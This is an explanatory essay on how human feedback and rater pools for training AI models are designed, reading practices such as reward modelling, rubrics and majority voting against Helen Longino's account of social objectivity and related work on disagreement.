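# Designing Human Feedback and Evaluator Pools by the Standards of Social Objectivity

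## How human feedback is collected and where a rater's judgement enters

In AI development, human feedback means the human judgements of a model's outputs that a developer uses to train or test the model. Raters give this feedback by labelling outputs, scoring them, or saying which of two is better. Research papers also call raters annotators or labellers. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists further names, such as crowdworkers and microtaskers, and treats them as largely interchangeable. An evaluator pool is all the raters from whom a developer collects judgements for a given task.

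Developers need raters because many of the qualities they want in a model are hard to define formally. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a reply to a frightened patient is tactful. Raters often disagree about such things, so someone has to decide whose judgement shapes the model. One standard for that decision comes from the philosophy of science. Helen Longino, its best-known advocate, holds that objectivity belongs to communities rather than to neutral individuals, and that a judgement becomes objective by surviving criticism from people who start from different assumptions. Whether a pool of raters could be such a community depends partly on what raters do and on how much other people have decided before the raters see anything.

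### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition November 2026) traces the usual procedure to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. The developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions and collects two or more of its replies to each prompt in a set. A rater then reads each prompt with its replies and says which reply is better. In an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the rater holds a conversation with the model, chooses between two candidate answers, and can add notes and rate the conversation overall.

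The answer scale often has more than two points. On a five-point scale, 1 means that reply A is much better, 3 is a tie, and 5 means that reply B is much better. Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no midpoint and forces the rater to choose. Those projects, like others since, kept only which reply won before training, so a rater who barely preferred A and a rater who found B intolerable leave the same record. Lambert points out that both replies may be wrong, in which case the rater has only marked the less bad one.

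Raters cannot judge every reply the model produces in training, so the developer builds a reward model to substitute for them. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) say that RLHF is appealing because it automates human judgement and so extends that judgement to outputs nobody has rated. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number.

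Engineers usually fit that number with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In words, every reply has a hidden score, and the further A's score lies above B's, the more probable it is that a judge prefers A. In symbols:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

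Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen reply two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. A larger penalty leads to a larger correction. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score replies that no rater has read.

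The formula has a term for each reply but none for the rater. When two raters choose opposite replies, it treats the difference as noise around one underlying score, whether one of them made a mistake or the two hold different views. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that the choice among ordinary annotators, experts and AI feedback determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. It also describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against treating it as a measuring device.

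In the last stage, the language model produces several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing greatly from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want, and optimising hard for it can produce replies that score well but aren't what people want. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of replies, but this still relies on somebody having compared them.

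Many developers buy those comparisons from specialist vendors. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions covering priorities and corner cases. A smaller contract of about $500,000 might then provide weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer will probably discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Outsiders see little of this process, and as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

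### Tests, and graders that are themselves models

Developers also use comparisons to test models. On the public site Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Chat products ask users for a thumbs up or down and, depending on the product, use those votes in training or only to compare models.

AI models now do much of the grading in both training and testing, partly because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI grader costs less than a cent. Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of this approach. In it, a language model compares two replies using a written principle, and its choice replaces the human rater's. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used rubrics, which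 are lists of criteria, often written for a single prompt.

Lambert reprints a rubric with ten criteria for judging replies to a request for five obscure artefacts to put in a museum exhibition. Some criteria require almost no judgement, such as whether the reply names exactly five artefacts. Others require a great deal, such as whether it conveys "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which the rubric lists as a hard rule.

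*EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a common way to turn such a list into a score. An AI judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets, with negative weights for faults, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose two criteria carry weights of 5 and 3, and a fault carries −2. A reply that meets the first criterion, misses the second and commits the fault scores (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. The developer can use this score as the reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presented the method as an alternative to rewards learned from preferences, with experiments in medicine and science.

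The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further and dropped the conventional reward model for tasks without an automatic check, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its model series. The model being trained also acts as the grader, using rubric-guided data, and DeepSeek reports that this requires only a minimal set of human annotations. Other companies may rely on people much more. Lambert says leading laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows the mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models.

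Part of the human judgement has therefore moved from rating replies to writing the criteria. HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, uses criteria that physicians wrote. In *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained one model repeatedly on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, each time with rubrics from a different source, and kept another 500 for testing. An AI model did the scoring in both training and testing, and the test used the physicians' criteria, so the physicians influenced the result only through what they had written. The content of the criteria matters a good deal, and so does how easily a model can satisfy each one. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes/no criteria curated by experts. Scores rose most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but the model still failed some of those about content and fact.

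Writing criteria is now a paid job. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people there wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made each answer ideal, spending several hours on each task. Nobody told the worker at the centre of the story whose model she was helping to train. In other projects, an AI model also drafts the criteria, usually following a person's instructions. One set of instructions, for science questions, asks for seven to twenty criteria, with a weight of up to 5 for an essential point and no lower than −2 for a common pitfall.

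### Where assumptions enter

A background assumption is a belief or value, often unstated, that makes a piece of evidence seem to support a conclusion. For example, someone who assumes that jokes are friendly will count a joke as evidence of a better reply. Both raters and the people who organise their work bring such assumptions. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists the decisions an organisation makes when it gathers feedback: the demographics and expertise of raters, the use of crowds or AI, the guidelines, the handling of disagreement and quality control.

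Guidelines are the written instructions and criteria for how raters or AI graders should judge, and they usually exist before any rater starts. Smart and colleagues argue that task instructions reflect the values of whoever commissions the labels, and that raters seldom have a way to question them. Some guidelines hold raters to a narrow set of principles, while others invite personal judgement. Sarkar and Faik observe that subjectivity can enter either way, because a rater still has to interpret the task.

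Recruitment determines whose interpretation enters the feedback. A developer chooses a platform, a rate of pay, a language and perhaps a required profession, and each choice affects who takes part. Most data annotation workers live in the Global South, according to Smart and colleagues, while the categories they apply often come from Western countries.

Quality filters come next. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, describes a prevailing practice of selecting raters by their past accuracy, their speed and how little they disagree with other raters. Accuracy and agreement are not neutral measures of competence, because measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which somebody wrote, and a rule against disagreement assumes that the majority has read the item correctly.

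Raters use their own judgement where the guidelines leave gaps. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. The design of the task also affects ratings. Munir and colleagues find a shift towards people checking labels proposed by a machine, and these workers more readily confirm a plausible label than do the extra work of disagreeing with it. An assumption in the machine's label can then be recorded as a human judgement.

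The last step is aggregation, which turns several raters' judgements into one label, score or decision. The simplest method is a majority vote. Aggregation happens even when each pair of replies has only one rater, because a Bradley–Terry reward model fits a single scoring function to all the raters' choices. When an AI grader uses a rubric, the weights combine the scores for each criterion, so whoever sets them decides how much tact counts relative to accuracy.

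### Measuring agreement

Developers commonly check a pool by measuring how much its raters agree. Raw percentages are misleading because people who label at random also agree some of the time. Inter-rater agreement therefore means agreement beyond chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce.

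Suppose two raters each mark ten replies as offensive or acceptable. They both mark four as offensive and four as acceptable, and they differ on two. Their raw agreement is 80%. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all twenty, ten of each kind, will differ, which is 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, roughly 0.62.

Now suppose that the raters both mark eight replies as acceptable and again differ on the other two. Raw agreement is still 80%. But the bag now holds eighteen marks of "acceptable" and only two of "offensive", so two random draws differ with a probability of 0.19, and alpha falls to about −0.06. Unlike raw agreement, alpha reflects the fact that the raters never agreed that a reply was offensive.

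However, alpha doesn't show why raters disagree. Two careless raters can produce the same figure as two careful raters who disagree about what is offensive. Alpha is therefore a poor target on its own. Smart and colleagues object to what they call a pervasive view in machine learning that high reliability on large amounts of data matters more than the qualitative side of the work.

### A joke and two groups of raters

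In a hypothetical case, a model gives two replies to the same question, one with a joke and one neutral, and the guidelines ask raters only which reply is better. The pool contains two groups, one with 90% of the raters and the other with 10%. In the larger group, 20% prefer the neutral reply. In the smaller group, 90% prefer it, because they read the joke as demeaning.

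## What makes a community's judgement objective, and whether this applies to raters

When the developer pools the two groups, the joke wins. The neutral reply gets 27% of the votes (20% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller one), and a Bradley–Terry reward model would score the joke about one point higher. The votes are counted correctly, and every rater has an equal vote. If objectivity only requires that no one person's preferences decide the result, the developer has achieved it.

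On Longino's account the developer has not, because nobody has examined the assumption behind the winning votes. Longino is an American philosopher of science who set out her view mainly in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She wanted to explain how people with their own values and interests can produce knowledge that does more than express them. She calls her answer contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because it treats observation and experiment as the best grounds for judging a theory, and contextual because it holds that what an observation supports depends on what else people assume.

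### Why evidence needs assumptions

The argument starts from the idea that data underdetermine a hypothesis, meaning that the same data are compatible with more than one. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), gives two reasons. A hypothesis covers more than anyone has observed, and it often concerns a different kind of thing from the data. For example, the data may be a correlation, while the hypothesis is about a cause. A scientist therefore can't get from the data to the hypothesis by logic alone.

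Researchers rely on background assumptions to connect data to a hypothesis. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), uses the example of researchers who find that a hormone and a behaviour tend to occur together. This correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour if they assume that hormones regulate such behaviour. If they assume instead that the hormone is a by-product, the same correlation doesn't support that conclusion.

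Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, uses Longino's example of measles to explain why this doesn't make testing circular, even though people could choose assumptions that favour their hypothesis. Someone who takes red bumps as a sign of measles assumes that measles produces such bumps and that the bumps aren't a hallucination, but doesn't have to assume the hypothesis, that this patient has measles. The evidence can therefore still count against the hypothesis, and people who disagree about what it shows can look for the assumption on which they differ.

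A rater's judgement has the same structure. The words of the two replies are the data, "the joking reply is better" is the hypothesis, and the two groups differ in what they assume about the joke.

Social values can enter reasoning through background assumptions. Longino argues that no mechanical procedure can remove every such assumption, so none can remove every value either. People can watch only for biases they recognise, and an assumption that everyone around them shares doesn't look like an assumption. Even a community that criticises itself vigorously will keep whatever none of its members thinks to question. Discussion can even strengthen such a belief, because it seems sounder the longer it lasts.

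People who don't share the assumption are better placed to notice it. Longino gives the example of feminist researchers in physical anthropology and primate behaviour who, from the 1970s onwards, drew attention to new data and found new connections between facts their colleagues already knew. She says a claim has narrow justification if it has survived criticism from every perspective available inside a community, and broad justification if it has also survived criticism from outside. If the developer had recruited only from the larger group, the friendly reading of the joke could have survived any amount of internal discussion and still had only narrow justification.

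Longino doesn't require people to drop an assumption once it has been exposed. Unless it conflicts with accepted data or with the community's other values, goals and assumptions, they need only acknowledge that it could be otherwise and become less confident. A developer may sometimes be right to respond to a good objection by keeping the label and trusting it less.

By Longino's definition, a community may accept a claim at a given time if its data support the claim, given reasoning and assumptions that have survived criticism from as many perspectives as the community can then draw on. Its discussions must also meet certain conditions. Objectivity in this sense belongs to communities, because no individual can supply all the criticism that her own assumptions need. As Sample puts it, a community is more or less objective depending on how far its practices incorporate criticism.

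### The four conditions

Discussion alone doesn't make a community's judgement objective, because one group can spread its subjective assumptions to everyone else without making them any more objective. Longino therefore sets four conditions that a community must meet, and her wording of them changed over the years in ways that matter for raters.

The community must have publicly recognised forums, such as scientific journals and conferences, for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. In her later texts, she calls these forums venues.

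There must also be uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to its members' criticism. A community that merely tolerates dissent doesn't qualify.

The third condition is that the community has public standards that critics can appeal to. Longino includes among these the research's aims, methodological rules, ethical guidelines and background assumptions. The standards oblige members to attend to criticism that bears on their aims, and allow them to disregard the rest. Outsiders may use the standards to evaluate the community's work without accepting all of them. People can also criticise the standards, by questioning some while temporarily holding others fixed.

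The last criterion is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino has called "tempered" equality since 2002. In 1990 she asked for authority to be shared equally among "qualified practitioners". The 1996 essay requires consensus to result from a critical dialogue that represents all relevant perspectives, and not from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters. The 1996 wording is more useful for a rater pool, because under the 1990 wording whoever defines "qualified" could decide in advance who may criticise.

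Tempered equality allows people's authority on a question to vary with their training and past record. A pharmacist's opinion of a drug dose can count for more than a novelist's. But nobody may dismiss the novelist's objection because of her class or nationality, and if her perspective bears on the matter, the community must include it.

### Does diversity help people find the truth?

Longino thinks communities that meet these conditions are better at avoiding falsehood. In *The Fate of Knowledge* she calls the exclusion of women and some racial minorities from science a cognitive failing as well as a social injustice. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, accepts much of the account but rejects this conclusion.

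Freedman argues that a theory that survives criticism from a diverse community has only been shown to meet that community's own standards, which may be poor. Whole scientific communities have accepted many false theories. Surviving criticism is a kind of agreement, and agreement doesn't show that a theory fits the world, even when the people who agree are diverse.

Longino answers that a theory based on bad standards eventually fails in practice, just as reading tea leaves doesn't relieve hunger. Freedman replies that this assumes the world reliably exposes our mistakes, which nothing in Longino's account of criticism establishes. Freedman is content to treat the agreement of one's peers as the best sense anyone can give to objectivity. She values diversity for a political reason, that it makes research responsive to a wider range of human needs. For her, the kinds of diversity that matter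 are therefore those that correspond to who benefits from science and who bears its burdens.

The dispute affects how a rater pool should be designed. If the case for diversity is purely political, a fair vote among the people affected might be enough. But if diversity also helps people find mistakes, a vote alone loses most of what a minority can contribute, because its members never explain what the others have missed.

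Freedman's conclusion is stronger than her argument supports. She shows that criticism from diverse people can't guarantee truth, but Longino had already written in 2004 that it offers no guarantees. Proofreading can't guarantee a text without errors either, and that doesn't make its value political. The question is whether criticism makes error less likely, and Freedman grants an important part of the case when she says that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to notice an unwarranted assumption.

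Suppose, using invented figures, that a person who shares an assumption has a 2% chance of noticing it and a person who doesn't has a 30% chance. If ten people who share it look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 18%. Replacing one of the ten with an outsider raises that chance to about 42%. Adding ten more insiders to the original ten would raise it only to about 33%.

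Noticing an assumption is only useful if the others respond sensibly, and a group can also argue itself out of a true assumption. So the reply supports only the claim that diversity helps people avoid error when they can criticise one another and the criticism has some effect. It also doesn't fully answer the objection. A failed experiment can reveal a mistake that an entire scientific community has made, but it is much less clear what could reveal that a whole community was wrong to judge a joke demeaning.

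Sample doubts that one can separate the political from the epistemic at all. He argues that Longino's conditions rely on a political liberalism close to John Stuart Mill's, and that anyone who prescribes a way of producing knowledge also decides who gets heard. If he is right, a developer that adopts the four conditions is also making a political choice, and should defend that choice both to people who don't share liberal ideas about debate and to those who worry that such ideas give racist views a hearing.

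### Whether value judgements can be objective

Much of what raters judge, such as tact or offensiveness, involves values. Longino wrote in 1990 that values "may not be subject to empirical confirmation or disconfirmation". The philosophers Sharyn Clough and Maya Goldenberg criticised her for this because they want value judgements to face the same empirical scrutiny as other claims.

In Goldenberg's example, a doctor is deciding whether to offer a patient a new therapy. A trial favours it, but the trial probably gave its comparison group too low a dose of the standard treatment, and the doctor learns that industry-funded studies tend to reach conclusions that suit industry. She decides to disregard the trial. Her distrust of such studies is a value-laden assumption, but she has evidence for it and didn't have to consult a community of critics.

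The example is a weaker objection to Longino than it looks. The doctor can know about funding bias only because other researchers compared many trials and exposed their comparison to criticism. The same 1990 book also allows that only some assumptions can be tested fairly directly against evidence. One of its cases is research on boys' and girls' mathematical ability that assumed both had received the same preparation. Other studies undermined this assumption empirically by finding that teachers treated boys and girls differently and so encouraged different skills. The research also assumed that mathematical ability takes only one form, which nobody had systematically tested.

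A judgement about the joke is also only partly testable. A survey can establish how many members of the smaller group find the joke demeaning, but not whether one person's humiliation outweighs the amusement of several others. People can still criticise an answer to that second question, for instance by pointing out that the developer's other rules give humiliation more weight, or that nobody who gave the answer has ever been the butt of such a joke. An answer that has withstood these objections has better support than one that nobody has questioned.

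Value judgements can therefore be objective in Longino's sense, though this doesn't mean they match some moral fact. Freedman's reading is more plausible for value judgements than for physics, because with values there may be nothing to appeal to beyond a community's standards. Even so, much ordinary agreement fails the four conditions, including that of a majority that has never heard the minority's reasons.

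More than one answer may survive criticism. Longino thinks communities with different aims can hold different, well-supported accounts of the same thing. But she recognises that some questions have to be settled, such as whether the materials for storing nuclear waste are strong enough, and that settling them after considering only one framework can be disastrous. A developer that has to choose a single default style of humour is in a similar position, though the stakes are lower.

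### How raters differ from scientists

Longino had scientists in mind, who argue in print, broadly share an aim and can revise the standards of their field. Science does not always work this well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025) describes evidence of bias in peer review by gender, language, nationality and prestige. It also describes how seldom scientists try to repeat one another's studies, and how results persist in the literature after others have contradicted them. Still, scientists have institutions they can criticise for such failures.

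Most rater pools have nothing comparable. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) observe that participants in many AI development tasks work in isolation, and that developers seldom ask for the reasons behind a judgement. Some interfaces have a box for notes, but it doesn't let other raters reply.

Raters also cannot expect their objections to change anything. They have few ways to question their instructions, and quality filters like those Munir and colleagues describe may remove them for disagreeing too often. On platforms that pay per completed task, raters also lose money when they stop to explain an objection.

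Raters do have common standards in their guidelines, which can be more explicit than the standards of many sciences. But raters usually have no say in writing them. In the joke case, the only instruction is to choose the better reply, so a rater who objects to the joke can't cite a guideline that supports her. Raters may not share an aim, either. Scientists in a field may all want to explain the same phenomenon, whereas one rater may want to express her own view, another to follow the client's instructions, and another to finish the batch.

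Equal votes give raters the same influence on the score, but Longino's condition of equal authority concerns a person's standing to criticise. A smaller group of raters can vote on every comparison for a year without the larger group learning why it objects. The company that pays for the ratings also decides which ones to keep, and Longino doesn't count a consensus as knowledge if it results from economic power.

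A rival account by the philosopher Miriam Solomon would require less of raters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, rationality belongs to the combined judgements of a community, and individual members may be biased as long as the biases are suitably distributed and the community doesn't abandon a theory with empirical successes that no other theory has. People who never speak to each other could in principle meet these conditions. However, Solomon relies on empirical success to identify the theories worth keeping, and judgements of tact have nothing closely equivalent to it.

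A developer might also say that ratings are simply data, so raters no more need to debate than people who answer a survey. This is reasonable when a rater reports that a joke offended her, because she is describing her own reaction and the developer has to decide what follows from it. But a rater who says that the neutral reply is better has already drawn a conclusion, using her own assumptions. Criticism has to reach whoever draws the conclusion, which is the developer in the first case and the rater in the second.

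### Who has to meet the conditions

The philosopher of science Rolin (2021) distinguishes ideals for individual scientists from ideals for the design of communities and institutions, and places Longino's four norms in the second group. The question for rater pools is therefore which community should meet these norms, rather than whether each rater is objective.

The raters can't meet the standards of social objectivity on their own. If a developer put them all into a well-run discussion, they would have a forum, but they could change only their own votes. They couldn't change the question, the quality filters, the rubric weights or the method of aggregation. The developer's staff can change all four, but if they criticise only one another, their conclusions have narrow justification at best.

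The community that has to meet the conditions therefore extends beyond the raters to the people who write the guidelines, the developers who decide what to do with the ratings, and the people whom the model's behaviour affects. Raters know where the guidelines fail on real examples. Guideline authors can explain what they meant and revise the wording, while developers control the filters and the training. Affected people outside the pool may reject an assumption that everyone inside it shares, and they are harmed if it is wrong.

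Drawing the boundary this widely makes the conditions easier to meet in one respect, since raters don't have to debate each of thousands of comparisons. They can do most of their work alone if they have somewhere to raise objections and somebody has to answer them. A rater in the smaller group might record why she finds the joke demeaning. The guideline authors could put her reason to other raters and some of the product's users, and the developer could then change the guidelines or explain publicly why not. The joke might still win the comparison, but the people responsible for the result would have examined the assumption behind it.

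However, the members of this community are very unequal. The developer pays the raters, chooses which affected people to consult and can ignore everyone's advice. It can make its pool more objective by giving others some control over these decisions, but if it keeps the final say, it won't fully satisfy the condition of tempered equality.

### A framework for disagreement in AI development

Fazelpour and Fleisher have applied these ideas to AI most fully so far. They draw on the philosophy of science, feminist and social epistemology (the study of how knowledge depends on social conditions), psychology and research on organisations. Their framework covers labelling data, testing models and writing rules for a model's behaviour.

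Their central idea is perspectival homogenization, which occurs when some part of an AI system's development unjustifiably suppresses disagreement or a diversity of perspectives that is relevant to the task. Suppression can be total or partial. In the joke case, a majority vote would record that the joking reply is better and discard the 27% of votes against it. A reward model would only weaken the minority's influence. If it were trained on the larger group alone, where 80% prefer the joke, it would score the joke about 1.4 points higher. Including the smaller group's votes reduces that lead to 1.0, but the joke still scores higher, and the score doesn't record why anyone objected.

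Homogenization can also begin before rating, if recruiters miss the relevant people, or happen afterwards, if a dataset's documentation gives only the final labels. This is a different problem from the more familiar worry that many companies will rely on the same few models. Two companies could each ignore the minority in their own rater pool and still build content moderation systems that make quite different mistakes, because the two majorities came from different populations.

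Fazelpour and Fleisher want developers to look for the problem throughout development, not only in the finished model. Correcting a model's outputs may fail if the fault lies in the sampling. Different teams, sometimes in different organisations, handle different tasks, so a team that labels data can control how it treats disagreement but not what a later team does with the labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher also see value in making hidden assumptions explicit and defending them, whatever effect this has on the product.

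They give four reasons why disagreement can improve knowledge, quite apart from fairness:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and ways of solving problems, and so make fewer of the same mistakes. Members of socially mixed groups also expect to differ, which leads them to share more information and prepare better. In uniform groups, people tend to overestimate how much everyone already knows and to keep dissenting views to themselves.
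- Some members of marginalised groups have a standpoint, a critical understanding of their social position that they have reached through shared reflection, and may recognise harms that others miss.
- Open disagreement creates an expectation that people will give reasons. It also divides the work, since each side looks for evidence for its own view and for faults in the other's. Groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.
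- Disagreement is evidence about how far to trust a conclusion. If well-informed people disagree about a label, a developer should be less confident in a system trained on it. If people reach the same label by different and independent lines of reasoning, the developer can be more confident.

These reasons don't depend on the task being a matter of taste. Fazelpour and Fleisher criticise the common assumption that disagreement over factual questions is just error that should be averaged away. They point to doctors who disagree about clinical data, and describe an evaluator who alone notices that an AI output threatens someone's privacy, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Under a majority vote, she would count as an outlier. However, they expect differences in background to matter little for routine or low-skill tasks, and they acknowledge that mixed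 groups can have more friction and communicate more slowly.

The framework divides each task into three stages. In the antecedent stage, before work begins, the developer decides whether disagreement could be useful and whose perspectives to include. The process stage covers how participants work and communicate. The developer can limit the drawbacks of discussion by choosing who sees whose views, and can ask people for justifications as well as verdicts. In the outcomes stage, the developer decides how to document the disagreement and what to learn from it. Choices at one stage can undo those at another. For example, careful recruitment achieves little if the participants then work in isolation and a majority vote settles every item.

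The argument is philosophical, and much of the research behind it concerns groups whose members talk to each other. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that this means developers can't get most of these benefits by recruiting a more varied pool and adding up its separate judgements. The evidential value of disagreement is a partial exception, because a split vote is informative even if the raters never meet. Longino's uptake condition requires more than the outcomes stage does. A developer could fully document and clearly communicate every disagreement without changing its guidelines, and by Longino's standard the criticism would have had no uptake.

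## Deciding what raters are asked to judge, and by what standard

In the joke case, the developer asked which reply was better and left the raters to work out what "better" meant. A developer that doesn't know what kind of question it is asking can't choose suitable raters or tell whether a split vote reflects rater error or a real difference of opinion.

### Taking a question apart

A rating question can have factual, interpretive and value components. A factual component concerns how things are, regardless of what anyone thinks, such as whether the dose in a reply matches the one on the drug's label. An interpretive component concerns what something means, such as whether the reply recommends the drug or only describes it. A value component concerns what is acceptable or more important, such as whether a chatbot should discuss doses at all with someone who hasn't seen a doctor.

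Many questions put to raters mix fact, interpretation and value. Suppose a user who missed a dose of a painkiller asks whether to take two next time, and the model replies that one extra won't hurt. The developer then asks raters whether this reply is harmful. Whether two tablets would injure the user is a question of fact. Whether a reader would take the reply as permission to double the dose whenever she likes is a question of interpretation, and how much risk to accept for a quick answer is a question of value. Two raters may both answer "harmful" for entirely different reasons. A pharmacist can settle the factual part, but her training gives her no special authority over the value part.

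The type of question can also change from item to item. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale. It runs from things anyone can observe, such as a word count, through tasks that guidelines can define well but that still leave room for reasonable disagreement, to tasks such as identifying sexist language, for which raters have to draw on their own experience and beliefs. One example is a classifier that separates evaluative religious speech from factual statements. Kraus and Kroll expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence calling certain religions the most peaceful is evaluative. But they expect a split over a sentence about the misery in some men's eyes that ends "Bless them!" Raters answer the same question about all three sentences, so a designer has to try the question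 on real items.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends splitting rating tasks into separate dimensions and deciding what would make an answer right on each one. Whether a dose is correct is a matter of fact, while a community's views determine whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs. Neither facts nor community views determine whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne would let the company choose, since it is the company's product. Coyne also considers whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a binding say in whether the model takes a stance.

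Someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne accepts this and points out that a single overall rating already contains an unstated weighting.

Developers also can't work out the answer to a value question from factual labels. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the object breaks a rule. Models trained on the factual labels made notable errors when judging whether rules were broken. So a developer that wants to know whether people think a reply breaks the rule against abuse should ask them that, and not just whether the reply contains a swear word.

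### Raters' own views or a fixed standard

The next choice is whether raters should give their own opinion or apply somebody else's rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these options descriptive and prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, raters say what they believe, and the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters set their own beliefs aside and apply one belief that the guidelines spell out.

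When raters disagree on a prescriptive question, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear or incomplete, so high agreement is a useful, if noisy, sign of quality. On a descriptive question, disagreement may be what the developer wanted to find, or it may come from carelessness, and the developer has to separate the two later. Reducing descriptive labels to a majority vote discards the differences of opinion they were collected to record.

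A social media company needs prescriptive labels because its model has to apply its content policy consistently, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs many descriptive labels. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. They complain that most language datasets suit neither purpose because their creators never decided which kind of label they wanted.

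To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives each group's raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Question and guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
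| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The group with the short definition was told to apply criteria, yet its members agreed no more than people who were reporting their feelings, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts divided them. The raters with the short definition had apparently fallen back on their own views. Lambert leaves open whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. In this small experiment, they followed a standard if it was detailed enough. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people could apply the detailed guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines defined hate speech well.

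Many instructions to raters are closer to the short definition. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request for the company's view, the community's view or her own. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of answers fragmentation, and suspects that it partly explains why raters so often disagree.

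Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might have, and small changes in a question's wording suggest one or another. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" is extending the developer's judgement to new cases. A rater asked whether most people would find a reply offensive is providing evidence about the community. A rater asked whether the system should be able to produce the reply at all is closer to having authority over the outcome. The descriptive approach doesn't separate the last two roles, because a rater's opinion could be either evidence about the public or a vote the developer has to respect. Coyne thinks the developer has to respect it as a vote only if the raters are a representative group and the developer has consented to their authority.

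These roles can't be combined freely. InstructGPT's researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it was consistent to screen applicants partly by agreement with their own labels. A developer that claimed to follow the community's standards while screening raters this way would get poor evidence about the community. It would also seem to have handed responsibility to its raters while keeping most of the control.

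### What a public standard does for criticism

Longino's condition of public standards seems to favour the prescriptive approach. If the guidelines forbid replies that belittle people, a rater who finds the joke demeaning can cite that rule, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why the joke doesn't break it. A rater asked only which reply she prefers can report her preference, but that gives others nothing to dispute. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so people can challenge it. Collecting raters' own opinions is therefore not always the more open method.

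However, a standard can also settle a contested matter before any rater sees it. Suppose the guidelines define a joke as demeaning only if it contains a slur. The joke in our case contains none, so both groups mark it as acceptable and agreement is nearly perfect. If a member of the smaller group still objects, that rating now counts as an error. The assumption that divided the two groups is now part of the guidelines, so raters can't dispute it through their ratings.

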